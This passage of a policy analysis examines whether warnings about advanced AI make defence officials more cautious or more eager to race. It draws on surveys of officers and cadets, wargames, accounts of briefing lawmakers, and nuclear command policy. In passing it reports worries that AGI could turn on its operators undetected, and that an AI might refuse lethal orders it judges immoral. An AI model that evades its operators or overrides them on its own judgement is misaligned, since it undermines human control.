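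The first article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the arms race, and how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

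Only the article quoting Musk made much difference. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but did little to increase support for cooperation. The nationalist article had little effect on either opinion. Every respondent had already read that a race was beginning, so that article had little to add, and the result offers little reassurance to an advocate who fears starting a race.

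The contrast between Musk's article and Hawking's is hard to interpret because they differed in both speaker and appeal. Readers may have trusted Musk more on this subject, or Hawking's talk of humanity may have distracted them from the danger. The contrast could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements gave six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level would still be about one in four.

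Many respondents saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Respondents' views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who wanted to cooperate with China also wanted to invest more in military AI. An official who held both views might respond to a warning by funding both talks and weapons, which would make him both a right ear and a wrong ear. In the invented example where a right ear adds 10 and a wrong ear subtracts 30, his net effect would be −20.

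People who read the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives, so the Center for the Governance of AI recommended that future messages explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. An advocate could do the same in a briefing by explaining how a new weapons programme would affect talks with a rival, instead of assuming the official will make the connection.

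The same survey shows what listeners may believe before a briefing. Respondents were asked about either American or Chinese AI research, and 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% for Chinese research. The Center for the Governance of AI warned that exaggerating China's ability could worsen tensions. In the race models, rivals who know they are close are often the least careful, so a listener who believes China is level or slightly ahead may already be inclined to hurry.

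Zhang and Dafoe's warning was about war between countries, and they did not test a warning that AI might escape everyone's control. In the one other question related to that subject, respondents estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on several problems. They gave the highest average, 48%, to making AI follow human values, and the lowest, 40%, to preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. If officials think similarly, cooperation may seem more realistic to them when the danger is a machine that neither country controls, but this is a guess from small differences in a public survey conducted before ChatGPT.

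### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College (*AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko 2026). The US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he wrote that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, and cautioned that the sample did not represent the whole military.

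Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which changes several features of a scenario at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally matched enemy. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy, how much control humans kept, how many people died, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated nine scenarios on a five-point scale, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

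| Feature of the scenario | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Humans keep some control | 0.68 |
| The system is fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision tested | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers responded to risks in a specific system. They trusted it less when it was less accurate or worked without human control, and even less if it was both fully autonomous and used for strikes. They cared most about civilian deaths. Domestic or international regulation made them trust the system more. This supports Baum's report that the people he met were receptive to advice about unpredictable AI and unintended harm. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future.

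Lushenko expected officers to trust a technology more if China or Russia also had it. They didn't, and some said they felt less confident, for example because China might have developed countermeasures. This is modest evidence against the fear that officers will want any technology a rival has. But the scenario mentioned the rival's access in one line, alongside eight other features, and an officer can want a technology to keep up with China without trusting it more.

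A second survey shows more clearly how officers' support for AI can differ from their trust in it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) surveyed officers at the same two colleges. They read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, while a baseline group read a scenario that specified neither. Compared with the baseline group, trust fell by 18.8% when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and support fell by about as much. Trust fell by 10.5% when AI made strategic decisions under human oversight. But when AI made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, support rose by about 6.5%, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

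An officer can therefore accept that a system may be unreliable and still want the armed forces to adopt it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences, and that they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. An advocate who thinks an officer agreed about the danger may have learned little about what the officer will buy. The advocate would learn more by asking what test result would make the officer cancel the purchase.

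The second survey seems to conflict with the first on whether rivals affect officers' trust in military AI. In the second, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of military AI forces the United States to adopt it also tended to trust it more. But this is a correlation, and officers who already like AI may be readier to think that their country must keep up. If so, telling a sceptical officer about China would not make him trust AI more. The conjoint experiment varied the rival at random and found no effect, so it is better evidence on this point, despite its small sample.

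Both surveys asked about imaginary systems, and no respondent had to spend money or explain a decision to a superior. Lushenko also notes that his experiment did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis. He cites research by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers' attitudes depended on largely the same factors. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to the United States.

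Younger people training to be officers may react differently. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. A warning about target recognition errors might therefore persuade a colonel but not a cadet, who would want to know how much the system helps.

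### A warning that changed what cadets did

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured behaviour as well as opinions. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aeroplanes and had up to ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Whether the advice was correct varied at random.

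The note that an adviser was still in testing is a mild risk message about a specific system. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI system or a person. A comparison group of 702 young people with university experience hardly reacted to the note, changing their answers 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. If officers behave like the cadets, telling them how much testing a system has had could change how they use it.

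The cadets were also less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. They followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed, compared with 9% for the comparison group. When the analysis was limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and other differences, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. The comparison group came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, mostly or entirely before people had used ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aeroplane doesn't depend on knowing about new technology. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and adjusting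 for practice scores may not fully account for this difference.

A warning can also make people too cautious about using a system. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some of these people may have been confident in their own answers. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A speaker who tells officers only that AI makes mistakes might encourage the same error, so the speaker should also explain when the system is reliable.

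The cadets' opinions resembled those of people who take both warnings about AI's risks and claims about its capabilities seriously. They were more likely than the comparison group to worry about the dangers of AI (36.2% against 16.2%), but they also found AI more exciting, saw more beneficial uses for it and were more inclined to reject the idea that it is sinister. They tended to doubt that AI is more accurate than people, while the comparison group tended to believe it. Worry about AI did not make the cadets hostile to it, so an advocate who measures success by how worried an audience looks could easily misjudge what that audience will do.

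The experiment is weak evidence of how officers would respond to broad warnings, because a system that misidentifies an aeroplane is still under its operator's control. The cadets also risked nothing by rejecting bad advice. To act on a warning that a whole programme is dangerous, an officer would have to argue against colleagues who want it, and perhaps against orders.

### Forty-three games about an AI race

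In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players do face the larger danger. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about almost 200 hours of play.

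In the facilitators' account, companies usually raced one another. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Most companies then sided with their home country, and the bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cyber-espionage was widespread, and theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.

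Players sometimes cooperated, usually after a government took control of companies or formed partnerships with them. Even when they agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. Over the four years, the facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the independence of states with opposing ideologies. Such a guarantee would lower the "enmity" in the race models, because losing would do each side less harm.

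Those models leave out the military attacks seen in the games. In Armstrong's model, a team that falls too far behind accepts the result, but in the games it could start a war. If real governments would do the same, a capability message about an unbeatable lead might endanger the leader too, since it gives the other side a reason to attack before the lead becomes permanent.

One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so a lack of warning doesn't explain why its players raced. But their racing doesn't show that warnings fail. The designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, and the stakes were imaginary. Without a version that leaves out the danger, nobody can say whether the players would have raced even harder.

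The evidence also comes from the people who ran the games. Facilitators influence play through the crises they introduce and the questions they answer, and they are likely to remember a dramatic war better than a dull agreement. Their worries about a race, especially one that leads to armed conflict, also grew significantly over the period. An outside interviewer can help them recall events more systematically but can't remove these influences.

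Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that actors who have enough resources and understand the risks are rare, and could do far more than others to increase or reduce the danger. They might race ahead or build destabilising weapons, or they might fund safety research and bring rivals together. On this view, understanding the risk makes powerful listeners more important, but doesn't determine whether they will increase or reduce the danger.

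The existing games might still reveal something about warnings, because the facilitators noticed that players knew more about AI risk as the years went by. Researchers could have someone code recordings or notes of the games without knowing their dates, then check whether better-informed groups raced less. Other things changed in those years, including AI itself, so a fairer test would be to brief half the groups about loss of control before play and give the rest an equally long talk on another subject.

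### How to test a warning about loss of control

An experiment could apply the same idea to individuals, such as war college students, procurement officials and legislative defence committee staff. Each would hear one of four briefings of equal length: a neutral description of AI, a capability message, a broad warning about loss of control, or the same warning with evidence that a rival would agree to a pause. The fourth briefing would test the suggestion from the race models that officials are more careful when they believe the other side will stop too.

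Afterwards, each official would divide a fixed budget between faster development, safety testing and talks with the rival, which forces a choice that Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could avoid. Officials should also do the exercise before the briefing, to show how each person's answer changed, because the average can hide these changes. If one in five moved money from faster development into testing and another one in five moved the same amount the other way, the average would stay the same even though the warning had made some officials more cautious and others keener to race. Some officials would change their answers regardless of the warning, and the group that heard the neutral briefing would show how many.

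The study would need more people than Lushenko's conjoint experiment. He could collect nine ratings from each officer, but an official who has heard a warning can no longer be tested as someone who hasn't. Suppose that after the neutral briefing, 30% of officials would put most of the money into faster development. Researchers would need about 160 officials in each group, or 640 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% after a warning, at the usual 5% significance level. With only 50 in each group, the share would have to rise to about 57% for them to have the same chance of detecting the change.

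The same study could measure leakage. Each official would write a short memo about the briefing for a superior, and another official would read the memo and divide the same budget. If the first official wrote about the power of AI but left out the danger, the second might choose to race even though the first had not. Researchers would have to assign briefings by office rather than by person, because colleagues who had heard different briefings would compare notes.

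Researchers have also randomised briefings about real decisions, rather than the imaginary budgets used in other experiments. Adam Zelizer described one such experiment to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. While working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He randomised who received which information so he could see how it changed their positions. The Niskanen Center adds that when the best-informed lawmakers change their minds, their colleagues follow. This would spread the effects of a briefing, whether good or harmful, to legislators who never received it.

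An adviser to a defence committee could copy this design by briefing members on a random selection of pending decisions, such as whether to fund independent testing of a weapon or support talks with China. Researchers could then compare votes and amendments on decisions with and without a briefing. Classified programmes would be harder to study because outsiders might never see the decisions.

The experiment would also risk causing the harm it was meant to measure, because many of the 160 officials given a broad warning might be wrong ears. Those most likely to race might also have the most power to do so. Researchers could reduce this risk by starting with retired officers, using only claims that are already public, and agreeing in advance to stop if the first groups moved towards faster development. Retired officers are safer to brief because they no longer control budgets, but they may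 not respond as serving officers would.

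## What people who gave such briefings report

Nobody has run that experiment on defence officials, but several people have talked to soldiers or legislators about advanced AI and recorded what happened. Most were judging their own work, and none had a control group. Still, they heard listeners ask questions and argue in their own words, which a survey with fixed answers would miss.

### Cadets at West Point expect no ban

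The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point. In this process, each AI designs a better one until machines far exceed people. The group considered whether the armed forces or another part of the US government might try to prevent this because of the risks. According to a footnote in Chalmers's 2010 paper "The Singularity", the consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build such an AI first. Chalmers added that an arms race might even follow once people grasped the consequences, since the US government would see a Chinese system as far riskier than its own.

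This seems to support Leung, who knew of no precedent for defence bodies absorbing a story about long-term risk, because the group discussed a danger and came away with a reason not to stop. But the cadets and staff were predicting what their government would do, not saying what they wanted. The footnote gives no numbers, and a cadet who disagreed might have kept quiet in front of the staff.

The group's argument also covered the case where one country stops while others carry on. In the race models, a government has much more reason to hold back if its rival will stop too. The argument depends on the AI's builder being able to control it. If nobody can, an American system is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and building it first brings no advantage.

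### Should anyone mention an arms race?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik quotes the footnote and asks whether people should publicise the idea of an AI arms race at all. A friend had warned him that governments might take the idea seriously and start the race earlier, leaving less time to make AI safe. If open discussion proved too dangerous, Tomasik's fallback was to promote international cooperation on other grounds, without mentioning AI.

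His gut feeling was that talking was "not too risky". Governments and cinema audiences were already familiar with the idea of very powerful AI. Governments also can't restrict a technology or verify an agreement about it unless they know what it is. He thought that describing the race would persuade more people to cooperate than a vague plea for world peace. He had hardly ever heard analysts of other arms races worry about discussing them in public, but he admitted that the people who worried most might be keeping quiet.

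Tomasik also thought governments that considered the problem decades in advance would be more likely to negotiate and less likely to panic. Most AI research was public then, so a country would lose little by waiting. That argument is little help to someone planning a briefing in 2026, when leading companies keep much of their research private and many advocates doubt that decades remain. His point about verification has lasted better, because inspectors still need to know what to look for.

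When Tomasik first posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader asked whether he had published an idea while still wondering if anyone should. He replied that people he had consulted beforehand, in two private conversations, generally thought sharing it there would do more good than harm. He wanted careful agreement before anyone promoted the idea to governments. Another reader suggested that governments might overlook AI until it was too late for them to build it first, and that people should encourage this neglect if it was happening.

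### Would it help if the US military took the risk seriously?

Someone later asked the forum's readers whether it would be good or bad if key parts of the US military took extinction from misaligned AI very seriously. (Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.) The questioner had three offices in mind. The first was the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which by this account spends about $3 billion a year and works mainly on nuclear risks. The second was the Pentagon's policy office, where the people to persuade were career civil servants two levels below the most senior political appointees. The third was a small group that advises the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

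The hope was that the military could multiply spending on AI safety research tenfold overnight. It is good at keeping secrets and could make companies stop sharing research that makes AI more powerful. It would also lend the subject legitimacy with the public. The questioner thought fewer than ten people needed persuading on the merits and everyone else would follow.

The questioner also warned that presentations that work in the technology industry fail in these agencies, and that a bad one could create permanent resistance to AI safety among civil servants. Even a persuaded agency might run a noisy and expensive programme that achieved nothing, and layers of middle managers could distort the research. The questioner did not mention Leung's worry that the military might hear the warning and decide to build the technology, and hoped instead that officials who understood the risk would be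 more careful about research that speeds up AI.

Readers disagreed. One thought more engagement was good because a government might need its security agencies to protect AI secrets and enforce rules. This reader thought speakers should manage the risk of garbled messages rather than give up. Another cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about coercion in the nuclear age, and warned that foreign governments could extract concessions from a Pentagon that visibly cared about AI risk. The questioner replied that it would be a massive improvement if China sometimes helped to slow AI in exchange for concessions.

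Another objection was that the military is hard to steer, because foreign intelligence agencies could exploit it if it were easy. The questioner answered that the military has more than a thousand partly independent headquarters, perhaps ten of which have the standing and money to matter. The questioner said that winning over any one of these would be enough, and bet that it would take six months.

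But if one headquarters can start a large safety programme, it may take only one to start a large weapons programme too. If a speaker briefs all ten headquarters and each has an independent 20% chance of responding by racing, the chance that at least one does so is about 89%. The questioner offered no evidence for the figure of ten, and the history of the atomic bomb gives little support to the idea that everyone else would follow. Lyman Briggs filed away the most important British report even though his committee had the president's backing.

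### Sympathetic staffers who did nothing

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Orpheus first consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance. Several encouraged the trip and many were unsure, but one fairly prominent person explicitly opposed it. Going ahead risked the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most optimistic about an action takes it even though others judge it harmful. Orpheus got the employer's approval, held a few meetings to see how they went, and then arranged more.

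The staffers were more open-minded than Orpheus had expected. They asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is, and some asked how to regulate AI without losing to China. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing or helping with legislation. But many staffers who seemed concerned about extinction had no plans to work on it and were glad someone else was thinking about it. Orpheus counted about four who cared a lot and were well placed to help, equal to 6% to 8% of the number of meetings.

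Most of these listeners were therefore neither "right ears" nor "wrong ears". Leung had expected belligerent people to ignore a warning, but here sympathetic people accepted it and still did nothing. Orpheus had listed losing control of AI among several dangers and rarely made it the main point, so the mild response doesn't show how the same staffers would have reacted to a talk focused on it.

### British parliamentarians and the word "extinction"

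Baum had mostly left superintelligence out of his conversations with officials. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, was much blunter, and mentioned extinction in the first sentence of a statement it asked UK parliamentarians to support. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign it.

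García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that one in three of the lawmakers she met supported the statement. She gave later figures in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-writer, gives a further count. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

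| Up to | Briefings or meetings | Supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 parliamentarians | One in three of those met | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them directly with parliamentarians | More than 100 | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | lgonza |

The campaign produced some parliamentary activity as well as signatures. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat of superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI contributed to the drafting of the amendment, which the House of Commons had not considered when lgonza wrote. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea also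 credits the organisation's work with prompting a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

These results undermine the early prediction that nobody would sign. The people who made it worked in Parliament and still misjudged their colleagues. Cadets and staff at West Point were also guessing what others in government would do, so there is reason to be cautious about their guesses too. But García Martínez also credits other causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, so some parliamentarians might have taken up the subject without a briefing.

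The message also spread beyond the meetings, which helped the campaign. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. If that rate applied to 160 meetings, the meetings produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so came from people who signed without one. García Martínez says that once there were 40 to 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing colleagues and recruitment became easier.

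Most of these listeners were not defence staff, however. García Martínez does not say how many sat on defence committees. In her later count, 22% of the parliamentarians belonged to the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which have no responsibility for defence. Backbench MPs can't order a weapons programme, whatever they conclude from hearing that AI will be powerful, so the campaign could do little of the harm that Leung feared. The statement also called for regulation that the government had already promised, so they had less to give up by supporting it than Churchill would have had by accepting Bohr's plan.

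The people with more power were hearing mostly from companies. Government records that lgonza examined list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. In the United States, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Some of them may help oversee the Pentagon, but it is too early to see any effect on what it buys.

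### People in the security world who accept the danger

The accounts closest to defence are less reassuring. In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded to write reports and brief US officials on AI safety, released a dire report on the dangers of advanced AI. The State Department had commissioned it, and the firm had interviewed more than 200 people, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Meyer, a former Department of Homeland Security official, responded in Nextgov/FCW's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024) that the country should guard against malicious use of AI while also "adopting AI to keep us safe", and praised the Defense Department's progress in doing so.

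Meyer drew two conclusions from the warning, one of which was that the government should use more AI. Some of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had likewise favoured both cooperation and more military AI. Meyer's call for more AI might be sensible if it meant better cyber defences, but it shows how easily an official can fit a warning into an existing plan to buy AI.

A legislator who fears uncontrollable AI could also respond by asking for military systems with fewer restraints instead of more testing. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 where members discussed their anxieties about AI. Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because the model judged it immoral. His worry, like the warnings from advocates, is about AI disobeying its operators.

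In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Ben Zweibelson writes for a military audience and accepts the whole of the broad message. He expects AGI within a decade. He recalls that strategists could until recently laugh as AI futurists "were escorted out of the room", which matches the disbelief that Baum encountered in 2018. He divides today's opinion into "boomers", who think AI will remain a tool that people control; "doomers", who expect catastrophe; and "groomers", who think careful management could lead to a paradise.

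Zweibelson understands loss of control. He argues that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could turn on its operators in ways they might not detect. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone. Yet he wants the "Free World" to "both win the AGI race and avert existential risks". He also thinks a country might launch a nuclear first strike to stop a rival that was about to win the race.

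The cadets at West Point had reached much the same position by 2010, but Zweibelson holds it after reading the warnings in detail. His other reading may partly explain this. He also draws on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose *Situational Awareness* calls for a government AI project to beat authoritarian rivals. An advocate who gives a briefing can't control what else the listeners read. Zweibelson is one author, though, and he was making a theoretical argument rather than reporting what the Marine Corps intended to do.

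An advocate could also usefully point out that his two goals conflict. If AGI can turn on whoever builds it, winning the race protects nobody unless the winner has first worked out how to control AGI. A speaker might ask such an officer what evidence would convince him that his own side's system was safe enough to switch on, and what he would do if he still lacked that evidence when a rival seemed close to building AGI.

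### What the speakers advise

Orpheus and García Martínez both say listeners wanted something specific to do. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier. Many congressional staffers asked Orpheus for draft legislation, and Orpheus would bring some next time, along with a one-page summary. A defence official might want a clause to put in a contract or a test to run before a purchase. The wartime cases suggest that specific requests matter even more with a defence audience, because an official who isn't given one may default to building the technology.

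García Martínez also recommends giving listeners words they can repeat, because parliamentarians have to explain their position to colleagues and constituents. One of her examples is "AI is grown, not built", which means that engineers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. This is good advice for a message that may leak, because people who repeat the phrase convey that nobody fully understands the system but reveal little about what AI could do for an army.

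She has a harder time with listeners who think AI is feeble. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys the coming change better than any polished pitch. That may be harmless in Parliament, but showing a general the same backflip draws attention to what AI can do. Examples of AI misbehaving, which she also recommends, would be safer for a military audience.

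Vocabulary can also change the message. García Martínez avoids jargon such as "frontier systems" and explains how AI works before saying that it might scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes AI risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which national security analysts already use. Its example of a threat is an attacker who uses AI to speed up cyberattacks. Officers will understand this easily, but it directs their attention to an enemy. A speaker who wants to discuss loss of control could call it a vulnerability in the officers' own systems, which gives them a reason to test those systems before worrying about a rival's.

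Building relationships takes time that busy speakers may not want to spend. García Martínez was once anxious about a short meeting that had started late, and was dismayed when her colleague let an MP queue to buy him a coffee. The colleague explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points seem to want only a signature. García Martínez also followed up relentlessly with politicians who had not replied, and some thanked her. Persistence may work less well with defence officials, who have security reasons to be wary of strangers who keep writing.

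Her firmest advice is to tell every audience the same thing. A speaker who changes the message to please one party will lose people's trust when they compare what they were told, so she warns against arguments that listeners can't repeat. The cheap-talk models support the same advice when audiences talk to each other. The level of detail can still vary. A missile officer can hear more about missile software than an MP does, as long as neither would feel deceived on hearing the other's briefing.

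### What a speaker would fail to notice

García Martínez and Orpheus both warn that their listeners were polite. Staffers don't tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time, so both speakers looked for actions such as introductions, follow-up questions or public support. A reader who replied to Orpheus and hath was harsher, claiming that congressional offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. That reader still agreed with Orpheus that building relationships is more useful than repeatedly exposing staffers to the ideas.

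Financial interests can also bias these accounts. lgonza and the co-writer declared their links to ControlAI, let its staff comment on a draft and concluded that it deserved more funding. Gladstone AI briefs senior officials about the dangers of AI and also sells AI training and AI-powered products for national security, so it can gain whether its listeners become more worried about AI or more eager to use it. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* found it strange that a new political fundraising group launched on the day Gladstone's report came out, with the report's co-author Mark Beall speaking for the group. These interests don't make the accounts false, but people with a cause or a business to promote have little reason to publicise meetings that went badly.

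Actions such as signatures are much better evidence that a briefing reached the right ears than that it reached the wrong ones. An official who responds to a briefing by proposing a crash programme will probably not tell the person who briefed him. Neither of García Martínez's accounts mentions a parliamentarian who responded by wanting Britain to race. Her first account does not discuss China. When a reader asked why, she said that China came up in conversations but that she had not set out to present a script.

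A rough calculation shows how much the result could depend on whether speakers notice wrong ears. It assumes that none of the 126 parliamentarians briefed directly seemed to be one. If a speaker would notice every wrong ear, the true share among similar listeners is probably below 2.4% (at 95% confidence). If a speaker would notice only one in ten, the share could be as high as 24%. If the one in three who signed count as right ears, there are at least 14 right ears for every wrong ear in the first case, but there could be as few as 1.4 in the second. If a wrong ear does three times as much harm as a right ear does good, the briefings are clearly worthwhile in the first case and could be harmful in the second.

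Researchers could check part of this from public records. Hansard, the official record of what members say in the UK Parliament, is searchable by name and keyword. Using ControlAI's list of meetings, an outsider could compare how briefed and unbriefed members spoke about AI before and after each meeting, counting calls to win an AI race as well as calls for regulation. Defence officials leave no such record, so someone other than the person who briefed them would have to interview them some months later. Before mentioning the briefing, the interviewer should ask what they had funded or ordered in those months.

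## Narrow messages: unpredictable AI in weapons and nuclear command

Defence officials have no equivalent of Hansard, but they publish policies, sign contracts and defend their decisions in court. These records help to test Baum's claim that a warning about unpredictable AI is "an easy sell" to people who manage nuclear weapons, and to see whether the same warning works for other weapons. Baum was largely right about nuclear weapons, where officers give up little by being cautious. With other weapons, officials accepted the warning in principle years ago, but in 2026 they fought a supplier that insisted on writing it into a contract.

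### Why nuclear officers already agree

At Leung and Baum's workshop, Baum gave the example of the new American stealth bomber, which would be able to fly without a crew. He expected the Air Force to keep a person on board for nuclear missions anyway, in case something went wrong. He said people who work on nuclear weapons are predisposed to think about rare but severe risks.

They have good reason to. A nuclear force must fire when the president orders it and at no other time, and nuclear warning systems have raised false alarms. In November 1979, American air defence computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

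A very accurate system can still be unacceptable. Suppose an AI system checks for a nuclear attack once an hour and wrongly reports an attack in one of every 100,000 checks. It would be right 99.999% of the time but would still raise a false alarm about every 11 years. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, and engineers have no real attacks to train or test the system on.

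The usual protection is to check one kind of sensor against another, such as satellites against radar. If two systems make that error independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million years. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, a single mistake can affect both, and much of the protection disappears. A speaker could usefully raise this point with officers who already accept the general warning.

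An air force also gives up almost no advantage by keeping a crew on a nuclear bomber. Baum explained that fighter aircraft gain most from faster and more powerful AI because they have to outmanoeuvre other fighters, while bombers are slow and gain little. Wartime leaders likewise tended to accept requests that didn't put them at a disadvantage.

Agreement is weaker where speed matters. In 2019, the American defence academics Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles left so little time to respond that the United States should consider an automated system for ordering retaliation. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said soon afterwards that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adding AI, and his view prevailed in public policy.

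### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the most important steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other commitments followed in late 2024, but they don't all cover the same steps.

| Commitment | What people must control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing the president's decision and to carrying it out | The policy of an earlier administration |
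| Framework issued with President Biden's AI security memorandum, October 2024 | The same actions | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not legally binding, with no means of checking |
| Defence authorisation act for 2025, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | A statement of policy that stands unless Congress repeals it |

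Suppose an AI system misreads radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles, and the president orders a launch. This would not break the promise that Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made, because a person made the decision. The word "informing" makes the 2022 wording more protective, because it also puts people in charge of the steps that inform the president. Even then, people can follow bad advice, as some of the West Point cadets did when an AI system misidentified an aircraft.

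President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex that might. It also directs agencies to protect the chain of command, which a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own would clearly break, so the omission is weak evidence of any change in nuclear policy. But the fullest public promise is now in a review that an earlier administration wrote, and the remaining law is narrower.

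### Did outside warnings produce these promises?

In the United States, the order of events suggests that officials mostly wanted limits on AI in nuclear command already. Shanahan was one of the military's keenest advocates of AI, and he made his exception for nuclear command three years before the posture review. When members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, they presented it as putting existing Pentagon policy into law. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the promises the United States, Britain and France had made.

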